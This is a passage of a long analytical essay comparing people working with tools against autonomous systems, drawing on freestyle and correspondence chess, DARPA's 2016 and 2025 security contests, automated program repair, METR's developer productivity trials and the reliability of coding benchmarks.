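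Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concluded that the teams mainly knew how to exploit an opening advantage, and that their superiority almost vanished without one. Hardware also mattered. The teams scored 50% in their 30 games against a private engine running on unusually powerful machines, and 58% against all the other engines.

### Two grandmasters with an old engine

In the summer of 2014, two organisers in California asked whether a grandmaster could make up the difference in strength between an old engine and a new one. Daniel Naroditsky, helped by Rybka 3, a 2008 engine rated about 3050, played four games against Stockfish 5, which was rated about 3290 and played alone. He drew one and lost three (Naroditsky, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*). In August Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-best player in the world, drew one game and lost one with Rybka's help (Klein,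 *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"*). Nakamura also played two games with an extra pawn but no engine, so those games don't measure the value of a team.

With a difference of 240 points, the Elo formula gives Rybka alone

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(240/400)) ≈ 0.20

per game, or 1.2 points in six. The two grandmasters scored 1 point in six. On the face of it, some of the best players in the world added nothing to a six-year-old program.

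Six games are too few to support that. If the grandmasters had added 100 rating points to Rybka, their expected score would have risen only from 1.2 to about 1.9. If we assume for simplicity that Stockfish would never lose, two draws in six games are compatible with a true drawing rate anywhere between 4% and 78%. Across that range, the grandmasters' effect on Rybka runs from making it about 420 points worse to making it about 160 points better.

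The baseline of 1.2 points is uncertain too. Nakamura's Rybka ran on a 2008 MacBook and Stockfish on an eight-core Mac Pro, so Rybka alone would probably have scored less than its rating implies. But Stockfish had no opening book in either match. The organisers could have settled the baseline by having Rybka play Stockfish alone on the same two machines, preferably for several hundred games.

Naroditsky's notes on his decisions are more useful than the score. Like an engineer correcting an AI's answers, he had to decide when to overrule the engine. He sometimes followed it when he shouldn't have and sometimes overrode it when it was right. In the first game he followed Rybka's top suggestion "blindly" and lost a pawn for nothing. In the second he defended well for 55 moves, then, tired, instantly played a move that Rybka had only briefly rated best. He thought the game would probably have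 been a draw if he had waited. In the third he rejected Rybka's correct advice to exchange knights and gave Stockfish the initiative.

In his one draw, he played the King's Indian, the opening he knew best, even though Rybka rated it poorly. A few moves later, Rybka's top choice helped him block the position, and eventually locked pawns left neither side a way through. Stockfish rated its own position as clearly better but moved its pieces back and forth for about 50 moves. Nakamura tried the same opening a month later and seemed to have shut down every line of attack. On move 115 he relied on Rybka's analysis of Stockfish's plan to open the position, and he lost.

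### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days for a move, so time pressure explains much less of what they do. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. In its 32nd world final they had 50 days for every ten moves. The champions of four finals won fewer and fewer games, as the crosstables in ICCF's *World Championship 18 Final*, ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* record, with dates from CCLA, an American correspondence league:

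| World final | Games per player | Champion's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 18th | 14 | 8 |
| 24th (2009–2012) | 16 | 6 |
| 29th (2015–2018) | 16 | 3 |
| 32nd (2020–2022) | 16 | 2 |

Three players shared the title in the 31st final. The American Jon Edwards won the 32nd on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he admitted to "considerable fortune", since one of his wins came from a clerical error. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum count, lists 119 draws in the 136 games. One player lost 13 of the other 17, so only four of the 120 games that didn't involve him had a winner.

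Edwards remembers when research could still win games. In one of his examples, a published book and the engines of the time recommended castling, which won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He found a rook move that led to an endgame he could win. The engines had not searched far enough to distinguish the two endgames. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a bishop move he had prepared before the game. At first glance the move seemed to lose a piece. He describes it as inspired by a human and confirmed by a computer.

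Edwards thinks neural-network engines, which spread shortly before he wrote, removed most of these chances. People may still be better at slow manoeuvring when the pawns are locked. He told Carter (2023), in *GM Jon Edwards 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, that computers remain "miserable planners", citing his game against Sergey Osipov in the world final. He manoeuvred for dozens of moves to make Osipov advance one pawn. Forcing it another square would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50. He tried another plan and the game was drawn, although his planning may well have been beyond any engine.

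This trend could continue with a final that has no wins at all. In *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, Tani (2026) told the ICCF's congress in August 2026 that 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws". The unfinished games may be the ones that someone is still trying to win, so a few could still be decisive.

### Nothing to add, or no room to add it

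One explanation for these draws is that engines have become so strong that people can add nothing. Another is that both sides already defend well enough to draw, so neither a better player nor a better engine can change the result.

The correspondence finals can't test the first explanation, because no engine plays in them without a human. One finalist may accept the engine's first choice on every move while another studies a position for a week, and both will draw.

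The draws are some evidence that play has reached a ceiling. If people added nothing but the game still had room for improvement, finalists with faster computers or more patience should sometimes beat the others. None of the finished games in the 34th final has been won that way. Draws also become more common as players improve in games without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, against less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. Wilhelm Steinitz, who won the 1886 match, already believed that proper play by both sides should end in a draw.

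*Human Champion of Computer Chess* (Edwards, 2023) reports that Russian players, whom sanctions had cut off from high-performance computers, finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Olympiad. Edwards thinks the lack of computing power was the main reason. If he is right, equipment still matters, but that is compatible with a ceiling. A player with a weak computer can fall short of the standard needed to draw, even if a player with an excellent one gains nothing by exceeding it.

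The ceiling also limits how large a rating lead a score can show. In the 32nd final, leaving out the player who lost 13 games, about 3% of games had a winner. A player who won all of those and drew the rest would score 51.7%, a lead of only 12 Elo points. In the 2014 games between teams and engines, 39% had a winner, so a side that won them all would have led by about 140 points. A human contribution worth 30 points could therefore have shown up in the 2014 results but not in a recent world final.

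For this reason, the drawn finals are weak evidence that people have nothing to offer. The 2014 games are better evidence, and they suggest that people contributed a little, mostly in the opening. Players could repeat the test with today's engines by starting from positions slightly worse for one side, with the team and the engine each playing both sides, so that more games have a winner. Until somebody does this on equal hardware, how much a person adds to a current engine remains unknown, although the person can't expect to win more games from the normal starting position.

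The distinction matters for anyone who uses chess to draw conclusions about other work, as Gwern and his opponents Narayanan and Kapoor do. If better machines simply made human judgement redundant, the same could happen wherever machines keep improving. But the result applies only to tasks with a similar limit if the cause was that chess play had little room left to improve.

### What software work has that chess lacks

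Chess has fixed rules and only three possible results. Kasparov calls it a "100 percent information game" because both players can see everything on the board. Users therefore never have to tell an engine what they want.

The engineers who maintain the image library have to ask what the goal is, because its owners may decide halfway through a repair that they would rather drop an old file format than make it safe. Success can also be unclear, whereas checkmate in chess is visible at once. A repair may stop a crash and pass every test, yet break a program that relied on the old behaviour, and nobody may notice for months.

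Securing software also has no natural end like a chess position so well defended that both players agree to a draw. Each new feature can add flaws, and an attacker who finds none in a software library may steal a password instead. This gives people more ways to contribute than they have in chess. It also gives autonomous AI more room to improve than a chess engine that already draws every game, because an agent that has found many flaws may still find more.

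Some parts of security work are closer to chess than others. A crash is as definite a result as checkmate, so a fuzzer can run for days without anyone judging its progress. Choosing which crashes to fix first, when engineers and time are limited, is less like chess because it depends on what users need.

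## DARPA's contests for autonomous bug finders, 2016 and 2025

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has held two computer security contests in which teams built systems to find and repair software flaws and could not intervene once the systems were running. In freestyle chess, by contrast, entrants could decide how much to leave to the machine. The first DARPA contest ended in 2016, before language models could do this kind of work. The second ended in August 2025, and all seven finalists used language models.

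### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams registered for the Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. It ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to the archive of DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The systems searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies, and attacked each other's copies with *exploits*, inputs that use a flaw to take control of a program or steal data from it. A repair also had to keep the program working at close to its original speed. Brumley, who ran the company that built the winning system, Mayhem, recalls in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that if a repair slowed a program by more than 5%, it could be better to keep the flaw.

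DARPA made the programs simpler than real software by running them on DECREE, an operating system that offered only seven basic services, compared with more than 300 on Linux. But the competing systems had to work from *binaries*, the machine code that a processor runs, without the readable source code. In *Mechanical Phish*, an account of the system that came third, Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) expected the contest's machines to struggle with real software.

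Mechanical Phish looked for flaws with a fuzzer and symbolic execution. The fuzzer changed an input at random, ran the program, and kept any input that reached new code as the basis for further changes. This is fast, but randomly changed inputs rarely pass a check for a specific value. If a program continues only when four bytes of the input match a particular value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

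Symbolic execution treats the input as a set of unknowns. It records each test in the program as an equation, and a solver calculates an input that satisfies the equations. It is slow because thirty yes-or-no tests in a row can produce more than a billion paths through the program. Mechanical Phish therefore used it only along paths the fuzzer had already taken, to look for branches the fuzzer had missed. Any input that reached a new branch went back to the fuzzer, which explored the code beyond it.

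Mayhem also passed inputs between fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing found 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution found 33%, but Brumley notes that the fuzzer often succeeded only because symbolic execution had brought it to the right part of the program.

The final scores are a poor guide to how well the systems found flaws. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 programs and its nearest rival 11, but Mayhem won despite doing nothing for about the last 30 rounds, according to fuzyll's *the only winning move* (2016). In *A Look at Resilience Breakdowns of Human-assisted Cyber Reasoning Systems*, Shoshitaishvili attributes the inactivity to a bug in Mechanical Phish, which sent out thousands of identical repairs and overwhelmed Mayhem. Systems earned points for keeping their programs running and lost some each time they installed a repair. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recalculated the results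 and found that a system that did nothing all day would have come third, just ahead of their own system, Mechanical Phish.

### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem went straight on to the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city. DARPA (2016) said this would be the first time a machine played in a contest that had always been for people. The organisers, LegitBS, adapted the contest to suit Mayhem. Their *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* explains that everyone would use DECREE binaries and the same connections to the scoring system as DARPA's machines had.

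Mayhem's 14 opponents were teams of people with their own tools, so the result roughly measures the gap between humans with tools and an AI working alone. Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, just behind a team with 73,368 and well behind the winners, PPP, with 113,555 (LegitBS, 2016). The opponents were very strong. One member of the third-placed team had recently broken into three major web browsers at another contest.

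Brumley calls Mayhem competitive because it was ahead of some teams on two of the three days. According to lecture slides from ISSISP (2017), human teams "easily" beat the machines. The scores aren't enough to determine which view is right, because a nearly idle system could score well under DARPA's rules. If the same was true at DEF CON, Mayhem could have had 63% of the winners' points while finding a much smaller share of the flaws.

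Brumley was also PPP's faculty mentor, so he knew how both sides worked. PPP's members once suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could track a program state too complicated for a person to follow. But it looked only for the kinds of flaw its programmers had anticipated, whereas people could invent new kinds of attack.

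The builders of Mechanical Phish had qualified for DEF CON as a human team, and they ran their system alongside the human players. It recorded what the players typed into each program and used those inputs as starting points for its own search. The machine found more than half of the combined team's total vulnerabilities after using human input. The team finished tenth. Nobody tested at DEF CON how the people or the machine would have done alone, but the builders soon ran an experiment to test this.

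### Putting people back into an autonomous system

*Rise of the HaCRS*, a 2017 paper by Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues, reversed the usual roles of people and tools. Their modified version of Mechanical Phish planned the search, and people did one kind of small task when it got stuck. The seven systems in DARPA's final had together exploited only 20 of 82 programs, leaving much room for improvement.

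In each task, a person typed input into a program to try to make it run code that no person or machine had reached before. The person got a short description of the program, examples of earlier sessions and a list of messages that the program could print but had not yet printed. The system also suggested words that the program might recognise. It then passed the person's input to the fuzzer to change further.

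The researchers ran each arrangement for eight hours on 85 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, every one of which contained at least one flaw:

| Arrangement | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| People alone | 1 |
| Fuzzer alone | 28 |
| Fuzzer and symbolic execution | 36 |
| Fuzzer and people | 48 |
| Fuzzer, symbolic execution and people | 56 |

The full combination found flaws in 20 more programs than the machine did alone, an increase of about 55%. It also did far better than the people alone, so this was synergy. The people were not security analysts, and their task was to reach new code rather than to look for flaws. The experiment therefore cannot show how the machine compared with a team of skilled people using tools.

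Most of the help came from 183 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They needed no knowledge of computer science and cost about $1,100 in total. The other five participants were computer science professionals who knew programming but not security. They found the only flaw that people discovered without the machine, in a calculator program that failed when someone created a variable with a blank name. Otherwise they made almost no difference, probably because there were so few of them. They worked on only 23 programs and contributed 115 of the experiment's more than 21,000 inputs. More technically minded helpers also seemed to get frustrated and give up sooner, perhaps because the researchers had simplified the instructions for beginners.

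One flaw, in a tic-tac-toe game that did not display the board, appeared only if the player finished a round and then typed "START OVER". Neither the fuzzer nor symbolic execution won a round. The workers won quickly and typed "PLAY AGAIN". The fuzzer then replaced that command with "START OVER", and the program crashed. Another program took pizza orders and expected the crust, cheese and toppings in that order. People reached 52% of its code, while the machine reached 19%.

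Symbolic execution changed one branch at a time, using a solver to calculate a value that would pass a given check. An input that passed the program's earlier checks often could not be changed to pass a later one. This was a problem in games, where winning takes a whole series of moves that make sense together. People could choose their moves by starting from what the program was for.

The researchers had also sorted the programs by whether a person could understand what they did. All 20 additional crashes were in programs that people could understand, such as games and recipe managers. Among the rest, the machine crashed five programs with or without human help. The overall increase also depends on the choice of programs, since the researchers kept only the 85 that a person could use by typing text. Workers like these would probably help much less with the image library, whose input is mostly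 compressed data.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues expected automation to replace this human contribution eventually, but did not yet see how. Meanwhile, DARPA decided to build on human work. When it announced the Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security (CHESS) programme, DARPA (2018) estimated that finding a single flaw took hundreds or even thousands of hours of mostly manual work. Machines could handle only a few types of flaw without people. According to DARPA's programme page, *Computers and Humans Exploring Software Security*, the other types depended on meaning and context, and there were too few expert hackers to find them by hand.

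In CHESS, the company that wrote the test programs gave them to both the researchers' systems and a control team, as Cromulence's *ACES Phase I* (2021) describes. According to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers add human ingenuity to automated security tool*, the control teams were professional security analysts.

Arizona State's own system had more basic problems. Shoshitaishvili's slides describe test programs that arrived with the wrong network port or without permission to run. A person could have corrected either mistake quickly, but the system could not report the problem and its human helpers had no way to fix it.

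### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's second contest used real open-source software, including the network analyser Wireshark and the file-transfer program curl. This time the systems had the source code, which was in C and Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the final using the finalists' code and the organisers' records. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 tasks, 48 of which counted towards the score. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most written by hand and modelled on old ones. Some tasks covered a whole project, while others asked the systems to check a recent change.

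All seven teams still used fuzzing, but added language models to it. Most had a model read the source code and write small programs that generated suitable inputs for the fuzzer. Five also had a model try to trigger suspected flaws directly, and passed even its failed attempts to the fuzzer, which could sometimes modify them to cause a crash. Teams gave the models different amounts of control. Trail of Bits, which came second, used cheaper models for narrow steps in a fixed procedure, while third-placed Theori let its agents make most of the decisions. The winner, Team Atlanta, ran many methods side by side, including eight different agents for writing repairs.

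Together, the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 22 of 59 and repaired 15 (DARPA, 2024). The final used different projects and gave teams more freedom, so better systems may not account for all of the increase.

The 54 is the total for all the systems combined, and a single system found far fewer. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their system, which came fourth, found 28 flaws and repaired 14. Six of the 28 were real, previously unknown flaws, so the system found 22 of the planted ones, or about a third.

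DARPA first counted 18 real flaws found across all the teams, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with repairs for 12. These flaws are some of the contest's most useful results because the systems found them in software that people use.

DARPA also reported an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney's slides for the award ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define this as the cost of any one success, which could be proof of a flaw, a repair, a correct verdict on a static analyser's report, or a set of these correctly grouped together. The slides give total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, the total would cover about 2,360 successes, which seems too many for seven teams and 63 planted flaws. The spending on language models alone would cover a more plausible 540, so the $152 may leave out computing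 costs.

Total spending comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's first count. A single team might have paid less per flaw, because the seven teams often paid to find the same ones. But the figure leaves out two years of engineering work.

DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. A bounty is the price of a real flaw in a product that matters to the buyer, so it isn't a measure of what engineers would have spent finding these 63.

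The 2025 contest could not measure the gap between autonomous systems and engineers with tools, because no engineers worked on the same tasks. The rules prohibited human interaction (Trail of Bits, 2025), and teams could not access their systems after deployment (*PatchIsland*, 2026). In 2016, DEF CON had provided human opponents within days of the contest. The later contests between language-model agents and people used other tasks and newer models.

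Zhang and colleagues compared the finalists with narrow automation. They ran an ordinary fuzzer three times on 16 processor cores, for up to six hours each time, and combined the results. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, though they had pointed it at the right parts of each project. The contest systems found 22 of the 29 flaws it missed. This is good evidence that language models added something to fuzzing, but it doesn't show how the systems would have compared with engineers choosing where to aim the same fuzzer.

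### What the machines still could not do

By 2025, language models could do much of what the Mechanical Turk workers had done for Mechanical Phish. Triggering one planted flaw required a valid PDF file containing a particular kind of form, and triggering another required a spreadsheet. Random changes almost never produce such files, but a model can learn the format from the source code and write a program that creates them. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but four of the 23 in Java, where inputs more often had to follow complicated rules. The contest systems found 14 more of the Java flaws.

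Some of this improvement may be due to having source code, which the 2016 machines did not have. The newer systems also had help knowing where to look. Of the 22 flaws they found that the fuzzer could not reach, 15 were in tasks that pointed them to a recent change.

The systems still had trouble getting past a flaw they had already found. A test program for PDF files contained several flaws that made it hang. Once the fuzzer had found an easy one, it kept hitting that flaw and could not reach the others. *Rise of the HaCRS* describes how a human analyst dealt with this problem in Android's media library in 2015 by fixing each flaw as the fuzzer found it, then running the fuzzer again to find deeper ones. None of the seven systems tried this.

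The systems also had trouble staying in operation, as Mayhem had nine years earlier. Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably caused the failures that kept Trail of Bits and Theori from scoring much in the later stages. Another team's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues think that reliability explains most of the difference in scores, and that a dependable system using only ordinary fuzzing and a simple repair agent could have finished in the top three. An engineer on duty could have cleared a disk or restarted a machine without knowing anything about security.

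Judging a repair was harder. Zhang and colleagues gave two standard repair agents proof of each planted flaw, then had experts read every repair that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 repairs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a simpler agent. One repair to a real image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The two highest-placed teams did better, with about 16% and 21% of their repairs wrong, but a maintainer would still have had to check each one.

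People had also done part of the work before the contest began. The systems received *harnesses*, the short programs that connect a fuzzer to the code it tests, and the organisers excluded five projects that lacked them from the scoring. The engineers searching the image library had to write their own. The contest was autonomous in that nobody intervened once it had started, but it did not include writing harnesses.

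### What planted flaws can measure

Planting flaws lets testers calculate recall and makes it less likely that a language model's training data already described those flaws. A contest that gives every system the same flaws and budget can compare them fairly, as long as the systems keep running.

The results still depend on which flaws the organisers choose. The organisers made some of the 63 flaws easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to test repairs. A few were artificial back doors marked with the word "flag", which an agent could simply delete. When systems had to check a recent change containing a planted flaw, the change was at most about 1,400 lines long. Changes without planted flaws, where systems could score only by finding real ones, ranged from about 3,200 lines to more than a million.

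Finding 86% of the planted flaws therefore does not mean that the systems would find 86% of the natural ones. They found 25 natural flaws, but nobody knows how many they missed. Even programs written for a test can contain more flaws than those planted in them. Cromulence's programmers introduced some by accident when they wrote the programs for CHESS.

After the final, DARPA paid the teams to look for flaws in important real software. The teams first had to adapt their systems to find naturally occurring flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. People contributed to these results along with the machines, because the teams could now change their systems and discuss the findings with maintainers.

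## Repairing programs

The engineers who found the flaw in the image library still have to remove it without breaking anything else. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but no single run of a program can prove that a repair is correct. Machines could therefore produce plausible repairs long before reliable ones.

### From a failing test to a patch

A *patch* is a change to a program's code. Automatic repair usually starts from a set of tests, which are short programs that each run part of the code and compare the result with the right answer. The bug makes at least one test fail, and the repair system looks for a change that makes every test pass.

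It begins by locating the fault. It records which lines each test runs, then ranks the lines by how closely they are associated with failure. One common ranking, the Ochiai score, gives each line

score = *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))

where *F* is the number of failing tests, and *f* and *p* are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. If there is one failing test and only that test runs the line, the score is 1. If 99 passing tests run it as well, the score is 0.1. The flaw in the image library would rank low, because opening any picture runs the line that multiplies width by height, and the answer is wrong only for very large numbers. A language model might still spot the problem by reading the line.

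Next, the system writes candidate patches. Older systems made small edits to suspicious lines, such as deleting a statement or changing a condition. A language model can write new code, often from a description of the bug in ordinary English. Finally, the system runs the tests on each candidate and keeps the ones that pass.

Passing its tests shows only that a patch works in the cases those tests cover. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives a small example in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave an agent a request from the users of Hypothesis, a Python library that generates test data. Users can ask Hypothesis for a value of some type, such as a whole number, but it stopped with an error if they referred to the type by an alias, a second name that Python lets people give a type.

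The agent's patch looked up the type behind the alias and generated a value of that type. If A was another name for whole numbers, a request for A now produced a whole number. But Hypothesis lets users register their own rule for a name. A user might have registered a rule that A should always produce the letter "a". The agent's patch would ignore that rule and produce a whole number.

The patch passed the tests for ordinary aliases and failed the last two, which covered registered rules. If the maintainer had not written those two, the patch would have passed every test, and users with their own rules would have received the wrong data without an error message. The original request did not mention registered rules, so the agent had to work out from the rest of the library that they mattered.

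### Repair before language models

In 2009, Weimer and colleagues introduced GenProg, which searched for patches by trial and error. They assumed that the code needed for a repair often existed elsewhere in the same program, so GenProg deleted, copied and moved statements at random. It kept the variants that passed the most tests and changed those again. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues et al., 2012) reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each.

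Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015) and found correct patches for only two of the 105 bugs. Most of the others amounted to deleting a feature. Deleting the code that reads very large pictures would likewise stop the image library from crashing, and no test would fail unless it opened such a picture.

Repairnator, a bot built by Monperrus, Urli and colleagues, watched open-source Java projects for failing tests and tried to repair the cause. The researchers submitted its patches under the name of an invented developer so that the projects would judge them as they would a person's work. *Repairnator Patches Programs Automatically* (2019) reports that human developers accepted five of them. This showed that a machine could write an acceptable patch, but five is very few compared with the thousands of failures the bot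 examined.

A bad patch can also mislead the person who reads it. In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao and colleagues asked 95 participants to fix bugs. Some were told only the bug's location, while others also saw a machine-generated patch. Good patches led to more correct fixes, especially for difficult bugs. People who saw poor patches did worse than those who had only the location.

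### Experienced developers with and without AI

By 2025, developers could have a language model do most of a repair. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR to see how much time this saved, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

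The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models at the time. When they could not, they used ordinary tools, including search engines. The trial therefore compared developers' work with and without access to AI, and did not test AI working alone.

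The tasks also included work other than repair. One participant, writing on domenic.me, described his 19 tasks as part of a backlog of bug reports, feature requests, infrastructure problems and missing tests.

Developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. The raw slowdown was 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted it to 19% because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

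The developers could ignore the AI, so anyone who knew when it would help should not have been slowed down. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output and another 4% waiting for it. Much of the slowdown may therefore have come from using the AI when it wouldn't help, as their mistaken forecasts would lead them to do.

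Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all software work. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well, and the AI often lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. Someone starting a small program or working in unfamiliar code might well have saved time with the same models.

### Why the follow-up could not settle it

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The trial again compared people working with and without AI, and did not test AI alone. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more).

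METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight ordinary ones, which take two hours each by hand and 5% less with AI. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to about 19, or by 66%. If the developer leaves the two large tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%. METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but a few missing tasks can account for most of the hours saved.

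METR had cut the trial's pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimated an overall speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions that its author chose to favour a large effect. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but its data are very weak evidence of how much.

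### An agent alone on tasks from the trial

For its 2025 *Research Update*, METR had an agent attempt 18 tasks from the first trial without human help. These tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial. Its patches passed all the human-written tests in 38% of runs, excluding runs in which it found the human solution online.

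METR staff then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to *merge*, or add to the project. Four of the 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and one did not properly do what the task required.

This comes close to comparing all three arrangements, because the tasks came from the trial that compared the other two. The developers in that trial worked until their projects accepted the patch, and few patches went unaccepted. The gap in early 2025 was therefore clearly negative for finishing patches to large, demanding projects. Its size is less certain, because an agent that wrote a mergeable patch 20% of the time would still have failed on all 15 tasks about 3.5% of the time.

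The comparison also gave the agent only one attempt, while developers could respond to a reviewer's comments. METR estimated that a person would need another 42 minutes on average to finish the agent's patches, or 26 minutes for patches that passed the tests. Either would save much of the 1.3 hours, yet developers in the trial had taken longer with similar models. One likely reason is that METR's staff could compare each patch with the finished human version. A developer working on a new bug doesn't have one and must first find out what is wrong with the agent's patch.

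### Whether maintainers would merge the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) asked project maintainers whether they would merge pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. The PRs were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports and requests. An agent receives the project's code and a report, and hidden tests determine whether its patch passes.

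Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 265 AI patches that had passed these tests and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each AI acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. With patches that failed the tests counted as rejections, the models' acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

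Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the reported bug. Patches that maintainers would have accepted rarely failed the tests. Maintainers also reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found one worth accepting for only one task.

The comparison favours the human patches in one way, because humans could usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the AI's style problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the result is better evidence of what tests miss than of what current agents can do.

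### Test scores in late 2026

Current models score close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 95.0% for its Fable 5. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, the two models scored 80.3% and 80.0%.

OpenAI recommended the SWE-bench Pro benchmark after finding that the older one no longer gave a useful signal. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents helped check the 731 public tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each suspicious one. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions leave out, while others accept incomplete repairs.

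A model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least 10 of the 80 points must come from broken tasks. Weak tests explain some of these points, but OpenAI's two reviews found weak tests to be the main problem in only 4.1% and 9.4% of tasks. On other broken tasks, models must have met requirements that the instructions omitted or contradicted. They may have guessed these requirements from nearby code or remembered the published solution, but the score can't be used to tell which.

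By November 2026, the results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* no longer included either version of SWE-bench. It gave scores on FrontierCode 2.0 instead:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% |

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spent over 40 hours on each, and defined what counted as mergeable in their own projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version graded patches using hidden tests and maintainers' criteria, covering correctness, damage to existing features, style and project conventions. A patch scored zero if it failed any essential criterion, and otherwise earned points for the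 criteria it met.

A score of 49.1% is therefore not necessarily the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Measuring the gap between AI working alone and humans with tools also requires a human score for comparison, because people working with ordinary tools might score well below 100%, as the merged human patches did in METR's review.

Functional tests are particularly weak at detecting security flaws, because a program can do everything its users ask and still let an attacker in. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, an evaluation by the security company Endor Labs, the model scored 82.1% on functional checks but only 34.1% on security checks. This gap is important for the image library, because the whole purpose of the patch is to remove a vulnerability.

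### Repairs in working software

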